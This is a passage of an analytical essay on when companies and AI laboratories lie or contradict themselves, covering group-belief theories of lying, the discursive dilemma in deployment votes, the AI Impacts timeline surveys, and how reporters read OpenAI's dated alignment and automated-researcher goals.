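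Marsili drops the requirement of an intention to deceive, which closes this loophole but also makes the spokesperson's innocent mistake a lie. A practical test is whether the directors correct her statement once they hear it. If they let it stand, they can no longer plead ignorance.

A company can also become sincere by changing its members. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, imagines that the tobacco company Philip Morris enlarges its board with people who sincerely think smoking is harmless, until the directors who know better are a small minority. On Lackey's account, the company now believes what it says and is no longer lying. Nagel thinks it is no less responsible than before. A laboratory could reach the same position without anyone planning it, if employees who doubted its safety claims resigned and were replaced by people who did not doubt them.

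### If groups only accept

If Wray is right that groups accept things but never believe them, no group can meet Lackey's belief condition for lying, and one could conclude that no organization has ever lied. A rejectionist can make this sound less absurd by saying that the directors of a tobacco company lied through the company. But sometimes no individual has lied. For example, a lawyer may read out a statement she believes on behalf of directors who know it is false but never said it themselves. The directors are to blame for letting her do it, but the company made the false statement, and people will still hold the company to it after every director has retired.

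The other possibility is to define a group's lie by what the group accepts internally. Lackey's main argument against joint acceptance accounts of group belief applies here too. If the board of Philip Morris resolves to accept that smoking is safe, then on this definition the company is not lying when it says so. Dunn, in his review of *The Epistemology of Groups*, finds this argument compelling against joint acceptance but denies that it refutes every view on which a group can believe what its members do not. If a company's charter fixes how the members' sincere opinions determine its view, the directors can't choose a convenient belief. Liam Kofi Bright replied to Lackey in 2020 that a definition on which such a company is not lying might still be useful for some explanatory purposes.

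A better version would compare the company's statements with the premises it acts on, rather than with the board's resolution. A company that says cigarettes are safe while setting aside money for lawsuits from sick smokers would then count as lying. But so would some honest companies, such as a laboratory whose release team assumes as a precaution that a new model is dangerous while its spokesperson truthfully tells reporters that the model is probably safe.

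To avoid this, the definition has to pick out the premises a company uses when it is trying to get the answer right, as in an internal forecast. The rejectionist is then looking at nearly the same evidence as someone who thinks groups have beliefs, and the two disagree mainly about what to call it.

### Forecasts, intentions and promises

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began *Intention* (1957) by comparing predictions with expressions of intention. A student says, "I am going to fail in this exam." A friend objects that the student isn't that bad at the subject. The student may reply that she was stating an intention, not estimating her chances. Her past marks are evidence for or against the estimate, but to defend the intention she has to say why she wants to fail.

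Some statements do more than one of these things. In another of Anscombe's examples, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theater. The doctor is expressing a decision, giving an order and informing the patient, and has not inferred any of this from evidence. A chief executive who says "We will release the model in March" may be doing all three. "We will solve alignment by 2028" has the same grammar, but a decision or an order cannot make a research problem soluble.

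Philosophers disagree about how confident a speaker must be to make a prediction. One popular view is that people should assert only what they know. John Williams described a man who looks at the sky and says emphatically that it will rain soon, while admitting that he doesn't know. Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, denies that predictions are true counterexamples to the knowledge view. Benton and Turri (2014), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, deny that a prediction has to be about the future. For example, a doctor might predict the result of a test on blood she drew yesterday. Benton and Turri instead connect prediction with the standards for expecting something.

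In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that assertion requires no more confidence than belief, which itself requires fairly little. If they are right, a laboratory that thinks a date is somewhat more likely than not might properly assert it, though a reader who holds the knowledge view would interpret the statement as a much stronger claim. The laboratory could avoid this confusion by publishing the probability.

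In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, even though they have evidence that people in their position often fail. He argues that they can still rationally believe they will succeed if success is up to them, because they settle what they will do by deciding, not by calculating odds. This helps to explain how a sincere goal can sound like a forecast. A founder who has resolved to meet a date may say "We will do it" with complete conviction, and a listener may think she has evidence about the odds.

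Marušić's argument applies better to effort than to results. OpenAI, for example, could control whether it kept its 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to alignment research. But no laboratory controls how hard alignment is, so a laboratory's resolve alone cannot justify believing that it will solve the problem by a given date.

A promise can be a lie even when the speaker expects it to come true. Marsili describes a university faculty that tells its students it will never again accept money from a disgraced donor. The faculty is almost certain that the donor will never offer, but it has secretly decided to take the money if he does. It believes that it won't take the money, but it doesn't intend to refuse it. Marsili calls this a lie because promising to do something also involves asserting that one will do it, and the faculty misrepresents what it intends.

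### Papers that their authors do not believe

Research papers may be an exception to some of these norms. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2021 that scientists can properly publish a main conclusion that is false, unjustified by the total evidence and not believed by its author. Their example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued between 1907 and 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consisted mainly of pairs of oppositely charged particles. Other physicists' experiments already counted against this view. In a private letter of 1910 he claimed only that the pairs were the best model so far. An experiment in 1912 showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which Bragg's particles could not explain, but the dispute had led to much productive research.

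The letter shows that Bragg was less committed to his theory than his articles suggested, but it doesn't quite show that he disbelieved it. The general argument doesn't depend on his case. A field needs people to develop and defend rival hypotheses before there is enough evidence to choose between them, and it would lose some of those hypotheses if everyone waited to be convinced.

Dang and Bright limit this permission to claims scientists make to other scientists, and hold statements to the public and policymakers to a different standard. AI companies often make the same claim to both audiences. For example, a company's researchers may argue in a paper that a new training method makes models honest, and specialists will read this as one contribution to a continuing debate. If the company repeats the conclusion to its customers, the permission does not cover that statement.

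### Four invented statements

In the first statement, a blog post, a company says its new model poses "minimal risk" of helping anyone make a biological weapon. Its safety team has estimated a one in five chance that the model would give serious help. The company has clearly asserted something, and on Hormio's view the safety team are the operative members on the question of how large the risk is. If the executives who approved the post accepted the team's estimate, the company lied. If the executives read the estimate and rejected it for stated reasons, the post may have been honest. If nobody consulted the team, the post was closer to bullshit.

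A chief executive tells an interviewer, "Personally, I expect human-level AI by 2028," while her company's internal forecast is 2033. She has authority to speak for the company, but by saying "personally" she signals that she isn't using it. If she believes the date, nobody has lied. If the company then quoted the date on its recruiting page without the "personally", it would be asserting a forecast that it thinks is probably wrong.

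The goal is harder to judge. A laboratory announces, "Our goal is to solve alignment by 2028," although nobody inside puts the chance above 3%. This reverses the case of the faculty, which had the belief but lacked the intention. If the laboratory has committed staff and money to meeting the date, it has the intention it expresses, and the statement is sincere. The announcement may still mislead readers, who will probably infer that the goal is within reach. If the laboratory has assigned nobody to the work, it is misrepresenting its intentions. If it had said "We will" instead of "Our goal is to", the statement would be a lie on Marsili's account even with the staff in place, because it would also express a belief that the laboratory lacks.

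In the last case, a company learns that an outsider has copied one of its models, and says nothing. Silence alone is not a lie on any of these accounts, because the company has stated nothing. But if the company had earlier promised to disclose every serious security incident and never meant to do so, it lied when it made the promise. If it changed its mind later, it has broken the promise, and readers who relied on that promise will wrongly take the silence to mean that no serious incident has occurred.

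### Two accusations

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to talk with a person about drawings and objects as he moved them in front of a camera. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that the exchange had not happened in real time or by voice. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts. In a note accompanying the video, Google disclosed that it had shortened the delays and answers, but not that it had typed the prompts. Google replied that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the video illustrated what using such a system could be like.

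Google's staff knew how they had made the video, so the doubt is about whether Google asserted that Gemini could already converse like this. On Lackey's account, it did if it meant viewers to think so. On Marsili's account, the video resembles the e-cigarette advertisement, because it suggested the ability without explicitly claiming it.

The other accusation concerned a safety check. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without first getting approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later withdrew the denial. It said further investigation had found that Bing had used an early version of the model that became GPT-4 and that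 the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Here the spokesman had authority, and his statement was explicit and false, but it is unclear whether Microsoft believed it. Some of its engineers presumably knew which model they had tested, and for Hormio their knowledge would count as the company's if it was available through the proper channels. But if the people who drafted the denial asked the wrong team and got a wrong answer, the company made a mistake, which it then corrected. If they asked nobody, the denial was closer to bullshit than to a lie.

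## How majority judgments on timelines, alignment and deployment can conflict

An outsider who catches a laboratory contradicting itself may suspect dishonesty or carelessness. But honest managers whose own views are perfectly consistent can also produce a contradiction just by voting. Suppose three managers vote on three statements:

- *p*: a rival will field an equally capable system within a year.
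- *q*: our safeguards hold at this level of capability.
- *r*: we should deploy on schedule.

All three managers agree that *r* is true exactly when *p* and *q* are both true. There is no hurry without a rival, and deployment is too dangerous without working safeguards.

| | *p* (rival) | *q* (safeguards) | *r* (deploy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | yes | yes | yes |
| Manager B | yes | no | no |
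| Manager C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers break a rule that every manager accepts and follows in their own answers. If the laboratory published all three results, it would say that a rival is close, that its safeguards work, and that it should not deploy, while also holding that the first two are together reason enough to deploy. No manager holds this combination of views. Majority votes on connected questions can be jointly inconsistent even when every voter is consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

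### From courts to committees

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in the 1980s and 1990s in courts with several judges. In the usual example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which he does if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it. One judge thinks both conditions are met, one thinks only that the contract was valid, and one thinks only that the defendant did what the contract forbade. Two of the three judges accept each condition, but only one accepts both, so the majority finds him not liable.

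The US Supreme Court faced a real case of this kind in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), an appeal by a man convicted of murder partly because of a confession. Five of the nine justices thought the confession had been coerced. A different majority of five thought that a coerced confession does not require a new trial if it made no difference to the verdict, and another five thought that this one had made a difference. Together these findings required a new trial, but only four justices would have ordered one based on their own views of all three questions. Justice Kennedy, who thought the confession had not been coerced, accepted the majority's finding that it had and cast the fifth vote for a new trial.

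Philip Pettit pointed out that the same thing can happen in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no replacement for majority voting works in general if it has to meet a few modest conditions.

### Why no equal-handed rule always works

The theorem places three conditions on the procedure:

- **Any consistent views are allowed.** The procedure must give a result for every combination of opinions the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent.
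- **Members count alike.** If two members swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Propositions count alike.** The group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The result must also be consistent and complete, with a yes or no on every proposition. List and Pettit showed that no procedure can meet all these conditions when a group of two or more people judges connected propositions like the managers' three.

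The managers' table nearly proves that a group cannot always reach consistent judgments if it counts all members alike and all propositions alike. Under those conditions, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat propositions with equal support in the same way. Two managers support *p*, two support *q*, and two support "not *r*", so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself as before. If it rejects them, it holds that no rival is close, that the safeguards fail, and that it should deploy, which also breaks the shared rule.

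The same conflict can arise in larger groups. If two people out of five accept both premises, one accepts only *p*, one accepts only *q* and one accepts neither, then *p*, *q* and "not *r*" each have three supporters. A similar arrangement is possible in any larger group with an odd number of members. An even-numbered group can split equally between *p* and its denial, so that it must accept both or neither.

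Requiring a larger majority doesn't help either. If the three managers must be unanimous, they avoid the contradiction only because they neither accept nor reject any of the claims.

There is a strong case for using majority voting to settle a single question. As List and Pettit note, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that for a choice between two alternatives, it is the only procedure that satisfies a set of attractive minimal conditions. Problems arise when a group votes on several questions that are logically linked.

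The paradox also depends on how the members disagree. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that it disappears if, roughly, the members can be lined up so that on every proposition all those who say yes stand to one side of all those who say no. The three managers cannot be lined up this way. C is alone on *p*, B on *q* and A on *r*, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. But if C also distrusted the safeguards and answered no to everything, the order A, B, C would work, and the majority's answers would be B's, which are consistent.

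The dilemma is therefore fairly unlikely at a laboratory whose staff differ mainly in how eager they are to release things, and more likely at one whose strategists and safety researchers disagree about unrelated questions.

### Premises, conclusions and deciders

The managers still have to decide, so they must give up one of the conditions. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote on *p* and *q* and derive *r* from the results. Both premises pass, so the laboratory deploys. It can explain why, and its three positions are consistent, but only A agrees with the decision. The managers have given up the condition that all propositions be treated alike, because nobody's opinion on *r* counts directly.

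It also gives people a reason to misreport what they think. B expects a rival within a year but does not trust the safeguards. She can stop the deployment by voting no on *p*, but the minutes will then record that the laboratory expects no rival within the year, a forecast only C believes. Anyone who later used the minutes as evidence of what the managers expected would attribute to B the opposite of her view.

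Under the conclusion-based procedure, the managers vote only on *r*, and the laboratory does not deploy. Two of the three support this decision, but the laboratory has no agreed reason to give for it. A spokesperson who blamed weak safeguards would contradict a majority of the managers, and so would one who said that no rival was close.

The managers could also appoint one of themselves to decide. The laboratory's position would then be as consistent as that person's, but it would ignore everyone else's. Laboratories are more likely to divide up the questions and assign each to its own operative members, who settle the group's view on it. Suppose B settles whether a rival is close and C settles whether the safeguards work. Both answer yes, so the laboratory deploys, even though B and C both think it shouldn't.

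The order of votes can have the same effect as appointing a decider. Laboratories seldom settle everything in one meeting, and later decisions usually have to be consistent with earlier ones. If the managers vote in January that a rival is close and in March that the safeguards hold, they are bound to deploy in June. If they vote first against deploying and then that a rival is close, they have to conclude that the safeguards fail, which is B's position. If they vote first against deploying and then that the safeguards hold, they have to conclude that no rival is close, which is C's position. The person who sets the agenda can therefore choose which manager's views the laboratory adopts. A working assumption that a team adopted early for convenience can constrain the team's later decisions in the same way.

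This is awkward for the summative account of group belief, which says that a group believes what most of its members believe and so attributes the contradictory set of answers to the laboratory. To be consistent, a laboratory must sometimes take a position that most of its managers reject. If it announces that deployment is justified, and a reporter finds out that B and C privately disagreed, their disagreement alone does not show that the announcement was insincere.

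### Which vote finds the truth more often

If the questions have right answers, one can also ask which procedure is more likely to find them. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, used Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem to answer this. Under this theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

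They found that voting on the premises is clearly better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. If two of the three managers are right about both *p* and *q*, those two form a correct majority on each question, so the premise vote gets everything right. But the premise vote can also succeed when only one manager is right about both, as long as one of the others is right about *p* and the other is right about *q*. *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), a later paper by the same two philosophers, calls the premise-based procedure "universally superior" for this aim.

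Rabinowicz and Bovens found that when only the final decision matters, the premise vote is still usually better, but the conclusion vote is more reliable in some cases. The table gives the chance that the laboratory makes the right decision about deployment, assuming that each manager has a 70% chance (an invented figure) of being right about each premise, independently of the others.

| True situation | Right decision | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
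|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* both true | deploy | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of them true | don't deploy | 83% | 89% |
| Neither true | don't deploy | 95% | 98% |

If all four combinations of *p* and *q* are equally likely, the two procedures are right almost equally often, about 81% of the time. The premise vote does slightly better when managers are right 80% of the time (90% against 89%), and the conclusion vote does better when they are right only 60% of the time (73% against 71%).

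The conclusion vote does well here partly because it tends to produce a no, which is the right answer in three of the four combinations. This tendency becomes a serious defect in a large group. Someone who is right 60% of the time on each premise has a 36% chance of being right on both. If both premises are true and 101 such people vote on deployment, they will reach the right answer less than 1% of the time, compared with about 96% if they vote on the premises.

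A laboratory that fears a wrong release much more than a wrong delay might welcome the conclusion vote's bias toward delay. It could get the same caution more openly by requiring a larger majority on whether the safeguards hold. The calculations also overstate the accuracy of both procedures, because colleagues who read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes, so extra voters improve accuracy less than Condorcet's theorem implies.

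### Averaging credences

Asking managers for probabilities instead of a yes or no removes some of these difficulties. Suppose the three give the credences below, and each treats *p* and *q* as independent, meaning that learning one was true would not change their credence in the other. Each can then multiply their two credences to get a credence that both are true.

| | *p* | *q* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
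| Manager A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Manager B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Manager C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The averages are consistent, because two claims can each be likely even when it is unlikely that both are true. If the laboratory publishes only the two figures of 0.63, a reader who knows that everyone there treats the questions as independent will multiply them and get 0.40, but the managers' average credence that both claims are true is 0.33.

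The difference arises because B and C are confident about opposite things. If two managers were optimists who gave 0.9 to both statements, and the third was a pessimist who gave 0.1 to both, the published averages would still both be 0.63, but the average credence that both statements are true would be 0.54. Readers therefore can't tell from the two averages which kind of laboratory published them.

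Averaging also makes the two statements look connected, though none of the managers sees any connection. On the averaged figures, the probability of *q* given *p* is 0.33 divided by 0.63, or about 0.52, which is lower than the 0.63 for *q* alone. Someone who adopted the averages would therefore have to treat news of a rival as evidence that the safeguards fail. Pooling the odds geometrically avoids this. Multiplying the three managers' odds on each statement and taking the cube root gives a probability of 0.68 for each statement and 0.46 for both.

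If *p* and *q* are unrelated, and the managers' average is a good estimate of each, the product of 0.40 may be a better forecast than 0.33. But a reader would be wrong to report 0.40 as what the managers think on average. A laboratory can prevent this mistake by also publishing the managers' average for the combined claim.

Medians are worse than averages. The median credence is 0.9 for *p*, 0.9 for *q* and 0.09 for both. These credences are inconsistent, because if *p* and *q* each have a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, so the chance that both are true is at least 80%. Taking medians brings back the discursive dilemma because the median manager is on the majority's side of every question.

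### Two dates from one survey

Large surveys of AI researchers have produced group answers that are hard to reconcile. The research group AI Impacts has run one such survey four times since 2016, with questions about two milestones. It defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when AI can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labor as achieved when people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers.

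The fourth edition dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2098, 56 years later. The gap was 105 years in the 2022 edition and 69 years in the 2023 edition.

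If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Anyone who gives the first milestone a 50% chance by 2042 should therefore give the second at least a 50% chance by then. But the respondents' combined answers put the 50% date for the second milestone more than half a century after the date for the first.

The gap between the forecasts for machine intelligence and full automation resembles a large-scale discursive dilemma but is unlikely to be one, because of how AI Impacts combines the answers. For the 2016 edition of the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) took the mean of the respondents' individual probability curves. If every respondent thought full automation at least as likely as machine intelligence by any given year, the mean would keep that order, so averaging consistent answers cannot have created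 the gap.

The gap also doesn't prove that any one respondent was inconsistent, because in 2023 AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, as *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* describes. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the other editions were very similar. Still, it would be strange if the people who happened to get one question expected a wholly different future from those who got the other. Probably either most respondents would have given conflicting dates if they had answered both questions without noticing the connection, or they understood the definitions differently.

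The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an analysis of earlier editions, points out that only the machine intelligence question included the assumption that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. A respondent who feared a war or a long ban on research could reasonably give a later date for full automation, though such fears would have to be strong to account for 56 years.

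Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Respondents who had to give a probability for a fixed year put machine intelligence about 20 years later than those who had to give a year for a fixed probability. According to the analysis, the researchers do not seem to answer from a self-consistent model of the future. Portfolio reports that the survey team says it is unclear why the gap is so large.

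Anyone who writes that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 has picked one of two answers. AI Impacts admitted in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that its headline date of 2059 was biased because it left out the data on full automation.

Each date also depends on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a probability curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment calls. The choice between mean and median can matter a great deal. When the latest edition asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

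The respondents also gave the 2042 date almost two years before publication, so it is not a current opinion. The people who ran the survey think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who have been publishing less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

### How often a laboratory would run into the dilemma

The theorem shows that no procedure meeting the conditions can guarantee consistency for every possible combination of views. A particular laboratory may still be consistent, because its members may never hold a combination that leads to a contradiction. Each of the three managers can hold one of four consistent sets of views, which makes 64 combinations. Only 6 of these produce the contradiction, so if all were equally likely, it would occur about 9% of the time. In very large groups with opinions spread just as evenly, the figure approaches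 25%.

Real opinions are not spread evenly, however, because colleagues share evidence, argue, and change each other's minds before they vote. Many groups also have established practices that avoid the problem, some of which List and Pettit examine in the working-paper version of *Aggregating sets of judgments*. The theorem does not apply when a chief executive makes the final decision alone, though the executive can still be inconsistent for many other reasons.

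When a company's texts give conflicting dates, a vote is therefore only one possible explanation. Different people may have written the texts, or the same people may have written them at different times, or one date may be a forecast and the other a planning assumption. To show that the discursive dilemma caused the conflict, an investigator would need to know how each member answered each question, which published statements rarely record.

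## OpenAI's dated goals and how readers took them

OpenAI has twice set dated research goals and then publicly explained the dates. In July 2023 it set a goal of working out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In October 2025 it set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some reporters presented these goals as predictions, though OpenAI's leaders also switched between the two, sometimes within a few sentences.

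### Four years to solve alignment

OpenAI published the first goal on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. It announced a new team called Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, check that people could trust it, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it work out how to align superintelligence.

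OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that "we're not guaranteed to succeed", but it was also "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". These phrases give a reader almost no idea of the odds, since "not guaranteed" fits a 5% or a 95% chance of success. The optimistic statement gives no date, so someone who expected alignment to take fifteen years could honestly have agreed with it.

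Two footnotes are more informative. In one, OpenAI said it was very uncertain how fast AI would develop, so it chose the harder target of aligning superintelligence rather than something less capable. Bratman's builder reasons the same way when she budgets for the highest price because she doesn't know the real one. In the other, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved, which means the company could not declare success on its own.

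The post was also a job advertisement. It described the problem as tractable and ended with an appeal to machine learning experts to apply. Employers have reason to sound hopeful to applicants, so this optimism is weaker evidence of belief than the same words would be in an internal memo.

### Leike's goal, plan and forecast

Leike said much more about the date in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He gave three reasons for choosing four years: it was ambitious, it felt achievable, and the results would still be useful if AI progress turned out to be very fast. Only the second reason concerns how long the work would take.

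He also planned backward from mid-2027. He wanted the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026. The four-year horizon was a working assumption, and Leike could say what would make him revise it. If AI improved too slowly to provide a good enough model, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive sooner, the team would have to change its plan.

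In the same conversation, Leike said he thought the plan was likely to succeed. He put the chance that some version of it would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan had brought up a play-money prediction market that gave the project only a 15% chance. Leike replied that the market was about succeeding within four years, which could be a much harder question.

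Leike gave no figure of his own for the chance that the plan would work within four years. That chance could hardly be above 85%, his figure for the plan working at all, but it could be far lower. A listener who combined "four years" with "85%" would have a forecast that Leike never made.

Filan also asked what would happen if AI advanced on schedule but the alignment research did not. Leike said the team would have to tell the public it had failed, and that "we are accountable to that goal". People can usually miss a goal without explaining themselves publicly, so Leike was committing the team to more than an ordinary goal would. He did not go as far as promising to solve alignment, a promise nobody could responsibly have made.

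The date could also mislead people about when OpenAI expected powerful AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host, Wiblin, passed on a listener's question about whether Leike expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most things people can, in roughly four years. Leike said nobody really knew how much time there was. He called the four years "a middle ground" between that uncertainty and the wish for an ambitious deadline that the team could still meet.

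Some early reports kept the distinction between a goal and a forecast. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) called the four years an "ambitious goal". The Decoder used the same phrase for the plan to build an automated alignment researcher, but then wrote that the team "expects" to solve the core challenges in four years. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI announces Superalignment initiative to ensure safe AI* went further, saying that the team "believes" a solution within four years is possible and "is convinced" that focused effort can achieve it. Tech Newsday took the four-year date from OpenAI's goal and added it to OpenAI's statement of optimism.

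### The compute pledge

OpenAI backed the goal with a pledge of computing power, or compute. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI controlled whether it kept this pledge, so the pledge is the best part of the announcement to compare with what the company did.

The pledge was smaller than many readers thought. Leike explained that "secured to date" covered the computing power OpenAI already had and what it had on order. That amount was fixed, so if the company's total later quadrupled, the pledged share would fall from 20% to 5%. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira left out "secured to date" and wrote that the company would give the team 20% of its compute. Wiblin's introduction to his interview gave the figure as "over 20%". Leike also corrected the idea that the compute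 was only for the team, telling Wiblin that it was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

Even the fixed amount was ambiguous. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that according to one person familiar with the team's work, there were never clear metrics for calculating it. The person listed three possible readings. Suppose, with an invented figure, that OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023:

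- If the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, alignment research would have the use of 2,000 chips throughout.
- If it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20%, it would have 500 throughout.
- If OpenAI could leave most of it until last, it might provide 100 to 200 chips for three years and then 1,400 to 1,700 in the fourth.

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said that it never received anything close to 20%. Its share came out of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

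Their account does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. The company had until mid-2027 to provide the compute, and it could have counted alignment work by other teams. But these defenses are weak, because OpenAI had called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" on the problem, and executives were turning down the team's requests while it was still far below the limit. A research team also can't plan much around a pledge that lets the company provide almost no compute for three years.

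The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. By then the team had published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

### Who still holds the 2027 goal

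Hardly anyone seems to defend the mid-2027 date now. When Leike left, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied with a statement about rigorous testing and security. The parts Kahn quotes contain no date for solving alignment. In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, who had followed Sutskever as chief scientist, said one central part of the problem was definitely not solved yet, again without giving a date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a long post from September, discusses how AI might help with alignment but does not mention the 2027 goal.

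OpenAI's newer schedule also conflicts with the old one. Leike wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, which would leave it a year to work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which it says could also do alignment research, by March 2028, eight months after the original deadline for solving the whole problem. Unless a much weaker system is enough, the company cannot keep to both schedules, so its planners have probably dropped the old one.

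If so, they owe the public the explanation Leike said they would have to give. OpenAI published the goal in its own name, so the goal still stood after the two people who led the work left. But Leike was describing what the team would do if it tried for four years and failed, and he may not have considered what the company would owe if it stopped early.

### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

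OpenAI (2025) announced the next set of dates in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Pachocki said it was unusual for the company to share its "internal goals". He said that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", but that OpenAI was currently using the dates to plan and organize its work. He also said he believed the intern was "actually quite close". He did not express the same confidence about the full researcher, a system that could carry out larger research projects autonomously.

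Altman then told viewers that "we may be totally wrong" and that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". Still, he said, "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He gave a slightly different warning in a post on X the next day: "We may totally fail at this goal" (reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

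Altman's warning that OpenAI might fail fits a goal, and his warning that it might be wrong fits a forecast. Pachocki's remark about planning adds a third use of a date, as a working assumption. One date can be all three, but a reader needs to know which of them OpenAI would defend if challenged.

Several reporters treated the goals as forecasts. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, quotes three of Altman's words but omits the "plausible" that qualified them. Bellan begins the article itself more cautiously, writing that OpenAI is "tracking toward" both systems. Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, used nearly the same headline and also wrote "tracking toward", so the two articles are probably not independent readings of the livestream. A writer at The Information called the dates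 Pachocki's "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expects.

Other outlets were more careful. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* kept the word "goal" and quoted the warning about failure. Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (2025) has an accurate headline, but its first sentence reports Altman as saying the company is "on track". Researchers have measured how often news reports drop hedges in general, but these few articles show only that the hedge was available to every reporter and some left it out.

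Reporters did have some reason to treat OpenAI's goals as predictions. Later in the livestream, Altman explained that the company might need to spend money on even more data centers than it had already committed to if the work Pachocki had described came to fruition, "which we think it will". He gave no date this time, but this was a forecast, and a much stronger claim than "plausible".

### Success by OpenAI's own measurements

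By the spring of 2026 Pachocki was forecasting too. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (The Transcript Desk) is an edited version of an interview in which he was asked about the dates, about six months before the first. He took the rapid spread of coding tools inside OpenAI as a sign that the company was on track. He also narrowed the target, saying he did not expect any system that year to handle an instruction as broad as solving alignment. In March, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the intern would do tasks that take a person a few days.

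On September 6, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements." The post defined "intern," so readers can compare that definition with the earlier descriptions.

| Date | What an intern was |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2025, Pachocki | A quite capable system that uses a lot of compute and meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers |
| October 29, 2025, Altman | A system running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the specialized chips used for AI |
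| March 2026, Heaven | An autonomous system for tasks that would take a person a few days |
| Spring 2026, Pachocki | A system that can carry out a specific technical idea, with less autonomy than a full researcher |
| September 6, 2026, OpenAI | A system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

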